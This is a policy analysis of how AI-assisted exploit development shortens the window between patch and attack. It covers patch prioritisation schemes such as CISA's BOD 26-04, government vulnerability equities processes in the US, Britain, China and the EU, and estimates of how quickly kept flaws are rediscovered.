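Attackers can also start studying a fix before most users can install it. Mozilla puts Firefox fixes in a public code repository, and for the flaws in the test, the median wait for a release containing the fix was 19 days. Linux fixes often take dozens of days to get from the main kernel to the versions people run, according to research that Pu and colleagues cite. Microsoft doesn't publish its fixes early, but its Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

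Suppose the 6,000 clinics that patch in the first week do so at a steady rate. An attacker who takes a week to build the exploit finds 4,000 clinics still unpatched, while one who takes a day finds about 9,100, even though the clinics patch at the same speed in both cases.

Most break-ins of autumn 2026 relied on older weaknesses, but a few attacks already fit this pattern. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a venture capital firm's newsletter article, describes a campaign that the security company GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August, one operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software with two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents wrote the exploits and broke into the first victim in under four hours. They eventually compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator used a cheap open-weight model, whose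 parameters are public, so anyone can run it without the developer seeing.

In November, Google reported an AI framework that analyses security patches and generates exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the framework was on an attacker's server and launched attacks without human help.

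Attackers may sometimes not need the patch to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a software developer whose AI agents found an undisclosed flaw well before the public patch, although the developer knew only roughly what the flaw was about.

### What "minus seven days" measures

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw, so it is negative when exploitation comes first. Mandiant's average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024, and its estimate for 2025 is −7, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploitation now routinely comes before the patch.

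This average is easy to misread because it combines flaws exploited before a patch is released with flaws exploited afterward. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 25 days before the patch and six flaws five days after it. The average is −7 days, but a company that installs every patch within four days is safe from attacks on six of the ten. Faster patching can't protect it from the early attacks on the other four. The average can also fall because zero-days make up more of the total, even if attackers aren't turning patches into exploits any faster.

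Patching matters even for flaws that start out as zero-days, because the first attackers often choose a few targets and keep quiet. In a 2012 study of 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş found that the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times once the flaws became public.

The dates behind such averages are also unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a dated record of a patch for only 15.7% of them. Most of the exploitation dates were the days a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the attacks began. In an early run, 40% of the dates were for the publication of exploit code, which one data collector had recorded as attacks.

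After excluding the doubtful cases, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 flaws whose patch record came after the exploitation record, by a median of 7.6 days. That median leaves out another 307 flaws whose patch record came first, by a median of 188 days, and it mostly measures the time from a catalogue listing to a Linux distributor's fix, so it doesn't confirm Mandiant's similar number.

Mandiant's figure doesn't measure AI's effect either. It covers 2025, and Kutscher wrote that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The experiments with Firefox, Windows and Linux patches are better evidence of AI's effect.

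### Four ways to rank a flaw

Few organisations can install every patch at once. Companies fixed about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month on average, according to research cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). At that pace, half of a backlog would remain after four months even if no new flaws arrived. The order of repairs therefore matters a great deal, and defenders commonly use four tools to set it:

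- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack needs an account or a victim's click, and how much damage it can do. A high score doesn't mean that anyone will attack.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates it from data on past attacks.
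- CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy counted 1,766 entries in November 2026, against more than 418,000 CVE records.
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the method that CISA and CERT/CC share, is a decision tree that leads to an action instead of a score.

AI could make forecasts of exploitation less reliable, because those based on past attacks partly reflect what human attackers found worth the effort. Microsoft, which publishes its own forecasts, had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

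The catalogue doesn't have this problem, since it records what attackers have done, but a flaw can enter it only after someone has become a victim. It is also incomplete. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered 3,758 exploited flaws from all their sources, more than twice as many as CISA lists.

In the version of SSVC in a guide by CISA (2022), analysts establish whether attackers are using the flaw or exploit code is public, whether an attacker could automate every step up to and including exploitation, and whether success gives total or only partial control. They then judge how much the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being depend on the affected system. These four answers lead to one of four instructions. "Track" means patching on the normal schedule, "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring, "Attend" means patching sooner than normal, and "Act" means patching as soon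 as possible.

Suppose a hospital and a bank both run three programs with newly announced flaws:

- A flaw in a file-upload library lets a stranger take over the server, and criminals are exploiting it with automated scripts. The hospital receives scans and referrals through the library, while the bank uses it only for job applications.
- A flaw in a payment program also gives full control. Criminals have used it, but they have to prepare each attack by hand. The bank moves its customers' money with the program, and the hospital runs the canteen till on it.
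- A flaw in a scheduling program lets a stranger crash it. Someone has published a demonstration, but nobody has attacked yet. The hospital schedules its operating theatres with the program, and the bank books meeting rooms.

| Flaw | CVSS score | In CISA's catalogue | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload library | 9.8 | Yes | Act | Attend |
| Payment program | 8.1 | Yes | Track | Act |
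| Scheduling program | 7.5 | No | Attend | Track |

The hospital should fix the upload library first, then the program that schedules its operating theatres, then the canteen till. The bank should fix the payment program first and its meeting-room scheduling last. Ranking by CVSS score gives both of them the wrong order, and following the catalogue would put the hospital's till ahead of its operating-theatre scheduling.

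A government can still do much of the work centrally, because whether attackers are using a flaw and how much control it gives them are the same for everybody. Whether an attack can be automated may differ between organisations, since a login requirement or a local network defence may stop a script. Gold Eagle could therefore help more organisations by publishing these facts about each flaw than by issuing a single national ranking of what to patch first, and the hospital and the bank would each add what only they know.

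### Directives for federal agencies

A binding operational directive is an order that civilian federal agencies must follow. CISA issues these directives under the Department of Homeland Security's authority. They don't apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). Contractors must comply only if their contracts require it.

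CISA's directives have moved from setting patching deadlines by a flaw's severity towards setting them by evidence that attackers have used it. BOD 19-02, issued in 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones in those systems, according to slides from CISA's *DHS Binding Operational Directive 22-01* (2022). BOD 22-01 created the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in November 2021. It gave agencies two weeks to fix most listed flaws and six months to fix those with older CVE numbers, whether or not the affected systems were internet-facing.

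BOD 26-04, *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, replaced both on 10 June 2026. Its deadlines depend on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and whether a successful exploit gives the attacker total control. CISA publishes the last three answers for every CVE number, so agencies only have to work out which machines are exposed. The four yes-or-no answers have 16 possible combinations. Tenable, which sells scanning tools, sorts these into five groups in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

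| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Flaw is not in the catalogue, but the machine is exposed and the exploit is automatable and gives total control | 3 days |
| Most other flaws in the catalogue, and several other high-risk combinations | 14 days |
| Lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable exploit that gives partial control of an unexposed machine | 60 days |
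| None of the four risk factors applies | Next major upgrade |

Agencies check for intruders because a patch closes the hole but doesn't remove anyone who has already come through it. Under CISA's guidance, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an agency should work out whether it is affected within two hours of a listing. It should then save the contents of the machines' memory, which a restart would erase, and install critical patches within the first day. By the end of the third day, it should have a report on whether anyone got in.

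The deadline for exposed machines with flaws outside the catalogue is probably the directive's best defence against AI-enabled attacks, because agencies don't have to wait until someone has been attacked through the flaw. The directive also leaves out the SSVC step of assessing how a flaw could affect the organisation's mission. That makes it easier to apply across more than a hundred agencies, but an agency's canteen till can get the same three-day deadline as the system that pays pensions.

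When CISA tried the criteria on one large agency, only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Chris Butera of CISA said CISA chose three days over 24 hours because three days is fast but achievable. Tod Beardsley, who once ran the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that so many agencies can meet them, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

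The first listings support Beardsley on frequency. Agencies had three days to fix four of the five flaws that CISA added between 11 and 16 June, according to the newsletter ENKVA. This is compatible with CISA's 1%, because that figure is a share of all open flaws on one agency's machines, including minor ones, while new catalogue entries are flaws that criminals or spies are using now. An agency that ran all four affected products would have had four emergencies in less than a week, even if they made up a tiny part of its backlog.

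AI may also reduce the number of flaws that can safely wait. Under CISA's 2022 guide, an exploit can count as not automatable because a person may have to adapt it to each target, but AI agents can increasingly do that. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, tells suppliers to assume an exploit is automatable unless they have evidence it isn't. If CISA adopted the same rule, much of the deferrable 60% would move into the 60-day group.

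Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. Cloud suppliers must follow FedRAMP's matching rules from the same day, and those that still don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. This penalty is much harsher than what agencies faced under BOD 22-01, which required status reports but didn't penalise missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

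### Whether a listing speeds up repair

Few public figures show how well federal agencies met the old deadlines. *FY22-23 Priority Goals*, a government performance plan, set a target for half of agencies to meet BOD 22-01's automated reporting requirement by September 2023, but an agency can report on time and still patch late. Agencies report through a CISA monitoring programme, and GAO, the congressional audit office, has recommended that CISA address problems with the quality of the programme's data, so any compliance rate based on that data would need some caution.

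Patching has worsened outside government. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. That is about three times the two-week deadline agencies had for most listed flaws. Most other organisations weren't bound by that deadline, though, so the gap is little evidence of whether agencies did any better.

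Verizon's percentages also don't show whether listing a flaw gets it patched sooner, because they include no comparison with unlisted flaws. Even that comparison would overstate the catalogue's effect, because organisations have other reasons to patch listed flaws quickly. Attackers are using them, journalists write about them, and software makers urge their customers to install the fix. The drop from 38% to 26% could mean that organisations became slower, or that they faced more listed flaws with the same staff.

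A better test would compare how quickly federal agencies and similar state governments repair the same flaw before and after it is listed. Both groups can see the catalogue, but only the agencies have a deadline. If repairs sped up equally in both, the information was probably enough. If they sped up only in the agencies, the deadline caused the speedup, and a voluntary list would do little for hospitals and utilities. CISA already scans agencies' internet-facing systems regularly, so it should have at least part of the data.

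### Equipment and organisations that can't patch quickly

Xiao and colleagues expect industrial controllers and medical devices to become even more exposed as exploits become easier to produce, because many of these devices can be patched only during fixed maintenance windows or run firmware that only the manufacturer can change. For example, a manufacturer might issue a patch for a flaw in the controller that runs a water utility's pumps, but installing it means restarting the controller, and the utility can stop the pumps only in March.

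Until then it needs a mitigation, a way to block the attack without repairing the flaw. It could disconnect the controller from the internet, make engineers log in through a separate protected machine, or block commands that the pumps never need. In its 2022 guide, CISA considers such workarounds worse than a patch because they tend to be more complex and demand more from whoever runs the system. People can also undo them, as when an engineer who is tired of driving to the pumping station plugs the modem back in.

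BOD 26-04 can give an agency longer to patch a machine if the agency takes it off the internet. No mitigation extends the three-day deadline for a flaw in the catalogue that allows total control. A utility isn't bound by the directive but could copy the first rule. It would still need a plan for such flaws, such as running the pumps by hand for a while.

Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities often lack the staff to patch quickly. A hospital whose contractor visits once a month can't meet a three-day deadline, even if it has ranked its flaws well. Ranking also takes staff time, because someone has to know what software the hospital runs and which machines are exposed. Tenable, which sells an alternative to ranking by hand, doubts that analysts at federal agencies can keep answering the directive's four questions manually for thousands of flaws. Even allowing for Tenable's commercial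 interest, it is hard to see how a single contractor could manage.

Shared services can take over parts of this work. CISA offers free scans that find known flaws on internet-facing systems, so a hospital that employs no analyst can still learn that its upload server is vulnerable. Someone still has to install the patch. Automatic updates remove that step for programs such as Firefox, but they are poorly suited to a pump controller.

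If the maker of the clinics' upload program hosted it on its own servers, installing a patch once would protect all 10,000 clinics the day it was released. The government could also set patching deadlines for the maker, as FedRAMP does for cloud suppliers. But a single break-in could reach the records of all 10,000 clinics, so hosting is only worthwhile if the maker is much better at security than the average clinic. The average clinic's security is poor, but a twelve-person company's might not be much better.

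Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 names these small operators. The White House gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and to create or expand programmes that improve AI-enabled defensive tools. The directives and guidance must also "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools and services for agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This access may include covered frontier models, which are AI models that the NSA director designates because classified tests show they have strong cyber capabilities.

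BOD 26-04 came eight days later and serves the first aim. The third aim is the one that matters to a small utility, but it includes no commitment of money or staff, and it covers the most capable models only "where appropriate".

Access to a powerful model would also help a rural hospital less than one might expect. If the hospital used it to search its software for new flaws, it would mostly produce reports for the software's makers, who already have more than they can fix. The hospital would benefit more from a modest tool that lists its programs, matches them against CISA's catalogue and drafts the steps for fixing each vulnerability. A state agency or hospital association could run that tool for fifty hospitals and spend the savings on technicians to install patches on site.

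## When the government that learns of a flaw may also want to use it

Suppose a foreign intelligence service keeps its files on a server that uses the same upload library as the clinics, and the NSA is the first to notice the missing check on file names. If the NSA tells the library's two maintainers, both the clinics and the foreign service get a patch. If it stays silent, it can copy the service's files until somebody else finds the flaw, but a criminal who finds it can copy the clinics' files too.

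The NSA faced this choice with a flaw in Windows. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had used the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its exploit. The WannaCry attack then used the stolen exploit on machines that still lacked Microsoft's patch, and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. But former officials told the newspaper that the exploit had produced extraordinary intelligence, so it isn't obvious that the NSA should have told Microsoft about the flaw at the start.

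An agency that wanted unpatched flaws used to have to find them, buy them or get them from an ally. Through clearinghouses and reporting laws, governments now also learn of flaws that other people found and want fixed.

| | How governments learn of other people's unpatched flaws | Public rules on keeping or using them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies may submit them to Gold Eagle or CISA | A review board decides on flaws that agencies find, with exemptions |
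| Britain | Finders may report them to the NCSC | A similar review inside the signals intelligence agency |
| China | Makers must report them within 48 hours | No known limit on use by the security services |
| European Union | Makers must report those under attack within 24 hours | Limits on who receives reports, but no ban on offensive use |

### The American equities process

The US government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the interests that each agency has at stake. The White House set up the process in 2010 but kept it secret until 2014, when the intelligence agencies had to deny that they had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the journalist Kim Zetter that in the early years only the NSA was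 reviewing the flaws it held, and not in the way the rules prescribed (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

The current charter dates from November 2017. Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board, including the Defense Department (for the NSA and the military's Cyber Command), the CIA, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat. A case goes through these steps:

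1. The agency that found the flaw sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The flaw has to be newly discovered and not publicly known.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to respond.
3. If they can't agree, the board votes. An agency that objects to the result can appeal to the National Security Council, the White House body that oversees the process.
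4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again a year later, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign states are exploiting it.

The board can also choose a middle course between full disclosure and secrecy. It can warn only selected organisations, restrict how agencies use the flaw, or tell the maker indirectly.

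Under the charter, the board's defensive considerations are how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The board also weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, whether the agency could get the same result another way, and whether disclosure would reveal the agency's methods. It also considers the damage to relations with companies and allies if the government's knowledge came out. These criteria would strongly favor disclosing the flaw in the upload library, which 200 products contain, and keeping secret a flaw in a radio that only one foreign army uses.

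Most cases will be harder to judge. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure expert who has criticised Gold Eagle, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk of many flaws, because it can't tell how many other companies have built the code into medical devices or banking machines. Log4j supports her point, since nobody had a list of the products that contained it. The board could easily underestimate how many people it would expose by keeping a flaw secret.

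The charter's default is disclosure, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, or receives from a foreign government under a similar arrangement, don't go through the review, though the agency must still tell the board's chair about them. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers has a strong reason to demand such an agreement, so the exemption probably covers many of the flaws that other buyers already have.

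### What the published numbers show

US officials used to say that the government disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed, but they didn't give the numbers behind the claim. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gave the first count. Senator Ron Wyden released it at the end of the Biden administration. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. The board reviewed 29 of them for the first time that year and had withheld the other ten in earlier years.

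If the 90% figure held for new flaws that year, the board disclosed 29 and kept no more than three. That would be a small stock, but it leaves out exempt flaws and those kept from previous years. The ten reversals show that the government had been holding at least ten flaws that it later decided people should fix. It hasn't explained what changed. If other attackers had started using some of them, an explanation would give the public useful evidence of how long kept flaws stay secret.

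The appendix is one page long, and the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 flaws the makers patched, although a law requires that count. Without it, the board can't learn whether its disclosures protect anyone. The law also requires public appendices going back to 2018, but only the one for 2023 had appeared by the time of Zetter's article.

That reporting duty is the only part of the process set in law. When the charter came out, Andi Wilson of the think tank New America pointed out that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen" (FCW, *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy*, 2017). Senators had introduced a bill that May to make the process permanent, but it did not pass. Jason Healey, a former CISA strategist now at Columbia University, told Zetter he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies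 would keep a flaw unless there was a reason to disclose it.

The number of cases may become a problem even if the default survives. The government disclosed fewer than one flaw a week through the process in 2023, while Anthropic was sending maintainers about 150 reports a week in 2026. If AI scans by government agencies found flaws at that rate, the board's members would have to respond to 30 cases a working day. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argued that the process must change to handle the coming flood of AI-found flaws. One simple change would be to disclose every flaw automatically after five days unless an agency asked for a review, which would save the board's time for the few flaws that an agency wants to keep.

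### Whether flaws sent to Gold Eagle enter the process

No public rule settles whether the government may use a flaw it learns of through the clearinghouse. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a role in the clearinghouse but doesn't mention the equities process. The charter for that process is nine years old, so it doesn't mention Gold Eagle. The answer probably depends on who found the flaw.

Zetter describes the board as reviewing flaws found by the government, its contractors and foreign partner governments. That list doesn't include flaws that Anthropic finds and submits for repair. A vote to keep such a flaw secret would also achieve little, because Anthropic could still tell the maintainers.

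But the order also directs the clearinghouse to find flaws itself. If government staff use an AI model to search the upload library and discover the missing check, the flaw is newly discovered and unknown to the public, so the charter should apply. The same goes for flaws that officials find while testing a covered frontier model before its release. If Gold Eagle's staff send every flaw straight to the affected software's maintainers, as the programme's purpose suggests, reviewers would have nothing left to decide.

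The German news site heise online argued in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* that, because the order doesn't require public disclosure, the NSA and others will end up controlling the flaws and deciding if and when they are fixed. This overstates the government's control over flaws that companies submit, since submission is voluntary and the finder keeps the right to publish. But it fairly describes what could happen to flaws that the government finds itself.

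The more realistic risk with submitted flaws is that an agency uses them while they wait for a patch. The equities process is for choosing between disclosure and secrecy, so a flaw already set for disclosure may never come before the board. Yet attackers can exploit the flaw until users install a patch, and thousands of AI-found flaws are still waiting for one. An agency with access to these flaws could have a steady supply of usable ones without a vote to keep any of them secret.

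Nothing public indicates that the NSA uses Gold Eagle this way. The White House announcement, quoted in Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, describes only defensive aims, such as getting repair information to defenders. The NSA could help rank repairs without seeing the reproducers by giving Gold Eagle a list of the products and types of flaw that matter most.

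CISA's 2020 template for federal agencies' disclosure policies already has suitable wording for a rule. It promises researchers that the agency will use their reports "for defensive purposes only". If the government made that promise for everything submitted to Gold Eagle and had an inspector check who opened each report, a foreign maintainer or a cautious AI company would have a definite commitment to rely on. Secret offensive use would still be hard to detect from outside, but it would violate a written rule.

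### Britain's process

In Britain, the people who repair flaws and the people who use them both work for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, whose defensive arm is the NCSC. GCHQ published an outline of its equities process in November 2018. A panel of technical experts tries to reach a consensus, starting from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. Disputed cases go to a higher board. The hardest go to a committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive, whereas in the American process the defensive side has to win a vote among ten departments.

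GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year, and an independent commissioner oversees the process. The process exempts flaws that allied governments have already assessed and flaws in software that its maker no longer supports. Hospitals and factories often run old software, and a warning would let them disconnect it even though nobody would write a patch. GCHQ doesn't regularly publish how many flaws it discloses and how many it keeps secret, so outsiders know even less about the results than they do in the United States.

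### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, companies that supply software or hardware in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* places this duty in Article 7. The duty covers every flaw, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Two days is rarely long enough to write a patch, so the ministry learns of most flaws while they are still zero-days.

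Accounts differ on who has to report. A podcast summary by the law and security site Lawfare attributes the duty to researchers. But according to HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, the rules only encourage individuals to report flaws to the product's maker. The maker then has to inform the ministry. Researchers may still feel pressure to go to the ministry directly. Alibaba Cloud didn't make Log4j, but after its engineer reported the Log4Shell flaw in that software to Apache in November 2021, the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't promptly told the government too.

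The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the rules jointly with the industry ministry and the internet regulator, and all three oversee them, according to the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021). The rules give no such role to the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service. The claim that it also gets the reports rests mostly on 2023 research by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. They used Chinese government documents and websites to trace how the industry ministry's database shares information with a national response centre, whose partners include bodies tied to state security.

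According to B2B Cyber Security, Cary and Del Rosso also suspect that the database supplies some of the zero-days that Chinese hackers use. In 2022, Microsoft saw that Chinese state hackers had used more zero-days during the first full year of the reporting rules, and judged that the rules were a likely cause.

There is much better evidence that Chinese state security can get the reports than that its hackers use them. Official documents can establish this access but not which reports were turned into attacks, and nobody has publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's report to a Chinese operation. The increase that Microsoft saw could have other causes, such as China's 2018 ban on its researchers entering foreign hacking contests, which kept their discoveries at home. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) argued in *Crash (exploit) and burn* that China had been directing the East Asian market for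 zero-days towards its own services since 2016. Intelligence officers with access to fresh flaws have very likely used some of them, but how much the reports have contributed to China's attacks is unknown.

The rule also affects disclosure outside China. Suppose five of the 200 products that contain the upload library come from makers with Chinese operations. CERT/CC wants all 200 makers to prepare patches for the same day, but if it tells those five about the flaw, they may have to report it to the ministry within 48 hours. If CERT/CC leaves them out, their customers are exposed on publication day. CERT/CC could wait to tell them until a few days before publication, which would shorten the ministry's head start but also leave the makers less time to write a patch. AI makes this dilemma more common because it finds more flaws in shared components.

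### Exploited flaws in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also makes companies report flaws to governments, but only flaws that attackers are already using. The duty took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of the law's other requirements follow in December 2027. The definition, quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission, so a researcher's harmless demonstration doesn't count.

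Suppose the clinics' upload program comes from an Irish company, which learns on Monday at nine that criminals are using the flaw. It has until Tuesday at nine to send an early warning and until Thursday at nine for a fuller notification with a first assessment. If the patch takes a month, the final report is due within 14 days after that. These deadlines come from *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies that break the reporting rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, but small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

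The company files everything once, through an online system called the Single Reporting Platform. Ireland's computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA get the report at the same time. The Irish team then passes it to its counterparts in every other EU country where the program is on sale. The law Brombach quotes requires the company to notify the authorities, although he describes this as publishing a report. Even without publication, teams in all 27 member states could learn of an unpatched flaw in a popular product within days.

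The Irish team can delay passing the report on in exceptional circumstances. Article 16(2) of the law allows this on justified cybersecurity grounds, for instance while the flaw is in coordinated disclosure, and a 2026 regulation sets out the conditions in more detail. In even rarer cases, ENISA at first gets only general information. The maker can ask for this if attackers have used the flaw in one country only, if spreading the details would create an immediate high risk, or if it would harm a member state's essential interests. The last ground is the most worrying, because a country might count an intelligence operation among its essential interests. But the maker has to raise it, which makes it harder for a spy agency to use the delay on its own.

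In October 2023, about fifty security experts, including the NCSC's founding head, Ciaran Martin, warned EU lawmakers about an earlier draft. They feared that dozens of government bodies would get access to a live database of unpatched flaws, that some would use it for spying, and that hackers might steal it. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes, and for a reporting deadline of 72 hours after a fix became available. The final law kept the 24-hour deadline and left out the ban.

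The experts were right about the missing ban, but the law covers only flaws known to be under attack, which answers part of their concern. CISA's catalogue shows that such flaws are a tiny share of the total. At least one attacker already knows about each one, so secrecy protects users less, and an early warning can help defenders look for break-ins. China's rule covers far more flaws that no attacker knows about.

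The initial notifications also don't have to include an exploit. They describe the general nature of the flaw and of the attack, and a spy agency would once have had to do a lot of work to find the flaw from that. That protection may be disappearing, because a rough description can now be enough for AI agents to find a flaw. The blogger Simon Willison, whom Schneier quotes, said the speed at which agents can do this seems incompatible with how open-source projects keep flaws private. A notification that names the product and the type of mistake may therefore reveal almost as much as a full report.

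There is little public evidence so far of how the system works in practice. According to Brombach, the platform wasn't yet available on 3 September, eight days before companies had to use it. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that it was live by 14 September. No public figures for notifications, late reports or delays seem to have appeared by early December. ENISA could publish those totals without revealing any flaw, and the number of delays on essential-interest grounds would be especially useful.

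### How long a kept flaw stays secret

The harm from keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on whether somebody else finds it. If that has probability *r* in any year, the flaw stays secret for *t* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*t*. The chance that somebody has found it after *t* years is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

Two studies from 2017 give very different values for *r*. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, used data on about 200 zero-days that a private group had collected for its own use. It estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stock in a year. The flaws lasted almost seven years on average before they were disclosed or a code change eliminated them. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 serious flaws in the Chrome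 and Firefox browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It estimated that two or more people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

| Yearly rediscovery probability *r* | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 16% | 25% | 34% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 15% | 39% | 56% | 68% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 20% | 49% | 67% | 79% |

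With RAND's estimate, a flaw kept for five years will probably still be secret. With either estimate from Herr and colleagues, it probably won't.

Much of the difference comes from which flaws each study covered. The private group kept flaws that it could exploit and expected to last, and it would have dropped any that others had already published. Herr and colleagues used public bug records from heavily examined programs, and some of the programs' makers pay rewards for flaws. Many researchers searched the same code with similar tools, so they often found the same flaws.

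The studies also counted different events. RAND compared a secret stock of flaws with public disclosures, so it missed any case in which a foreign intelligence service found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to the makers, which can miss later rediscoveries because people have little reason to report a flaw that has already been patched. The flaws RAND studied look more like those an intelligence agency would keep, so its estimate was probably the better guide for the NSA in 2017, though likely too low.

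The formula also treats every flaw as equally hard to find. But the easy ones are found first, leaving the harder ones, so *r* for a given stock should fall over time. This decline helps an agency only while searchers' tools stay much the same.

### What AI search changes

Those tools have changed a great deal since 2017. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) offers a simple way to include AI in the calculation. In its model, the number of flaws found in a period equals the number still hidden multiplied by a discovery rate, and AI multiplies that rate by a factor *k*. If *k* is ten, one year of searching finds as many flaws as ten years did before. A yearly discovery probability of *r* then becomes 1 − (1 − *r*)^10, which raises RAND's 5.7% to 44%. A flaw kept for three years would have an 83% chance of discovery, compared with 16% before.

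A factor of ten is plausible for Linux. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said in April that they had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. He added that two people now reported the same bug "on a daily basis", which had never happened before (Willison, 2026). According to the kernel's documentation, quoted by Slashdot, several researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day. Linus Torvalds concluded that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*).

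Makers of commercial software are also using AI to search their own products for flaws. In April, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. Any intelligence agency keeping a SharePoint flaw secret that spring had good reason to expect that others would find it too.

Daily duplicates are evidence about the flaws that AI finds easily, though, and an agency may be keeping harder ones. Several experiments have tested how often one model finds what another model or a person has found:

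- Seven models in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) searched the compiled code of a December 2025 version of Windows. They found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed over the next nine months, or 25%. Their 110 findings of flaws still present in September came down to 70 separate defects, and at least 30 of those turned up only once.
- *HoF-Bench* tested ten cheap models on flaws that AI systems had already found. Most of the flaws could be found again, but never all in a single run. Four runs of a model found about 12 to 20 more than one run, and spreading the runs across different models worked better still, *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports.
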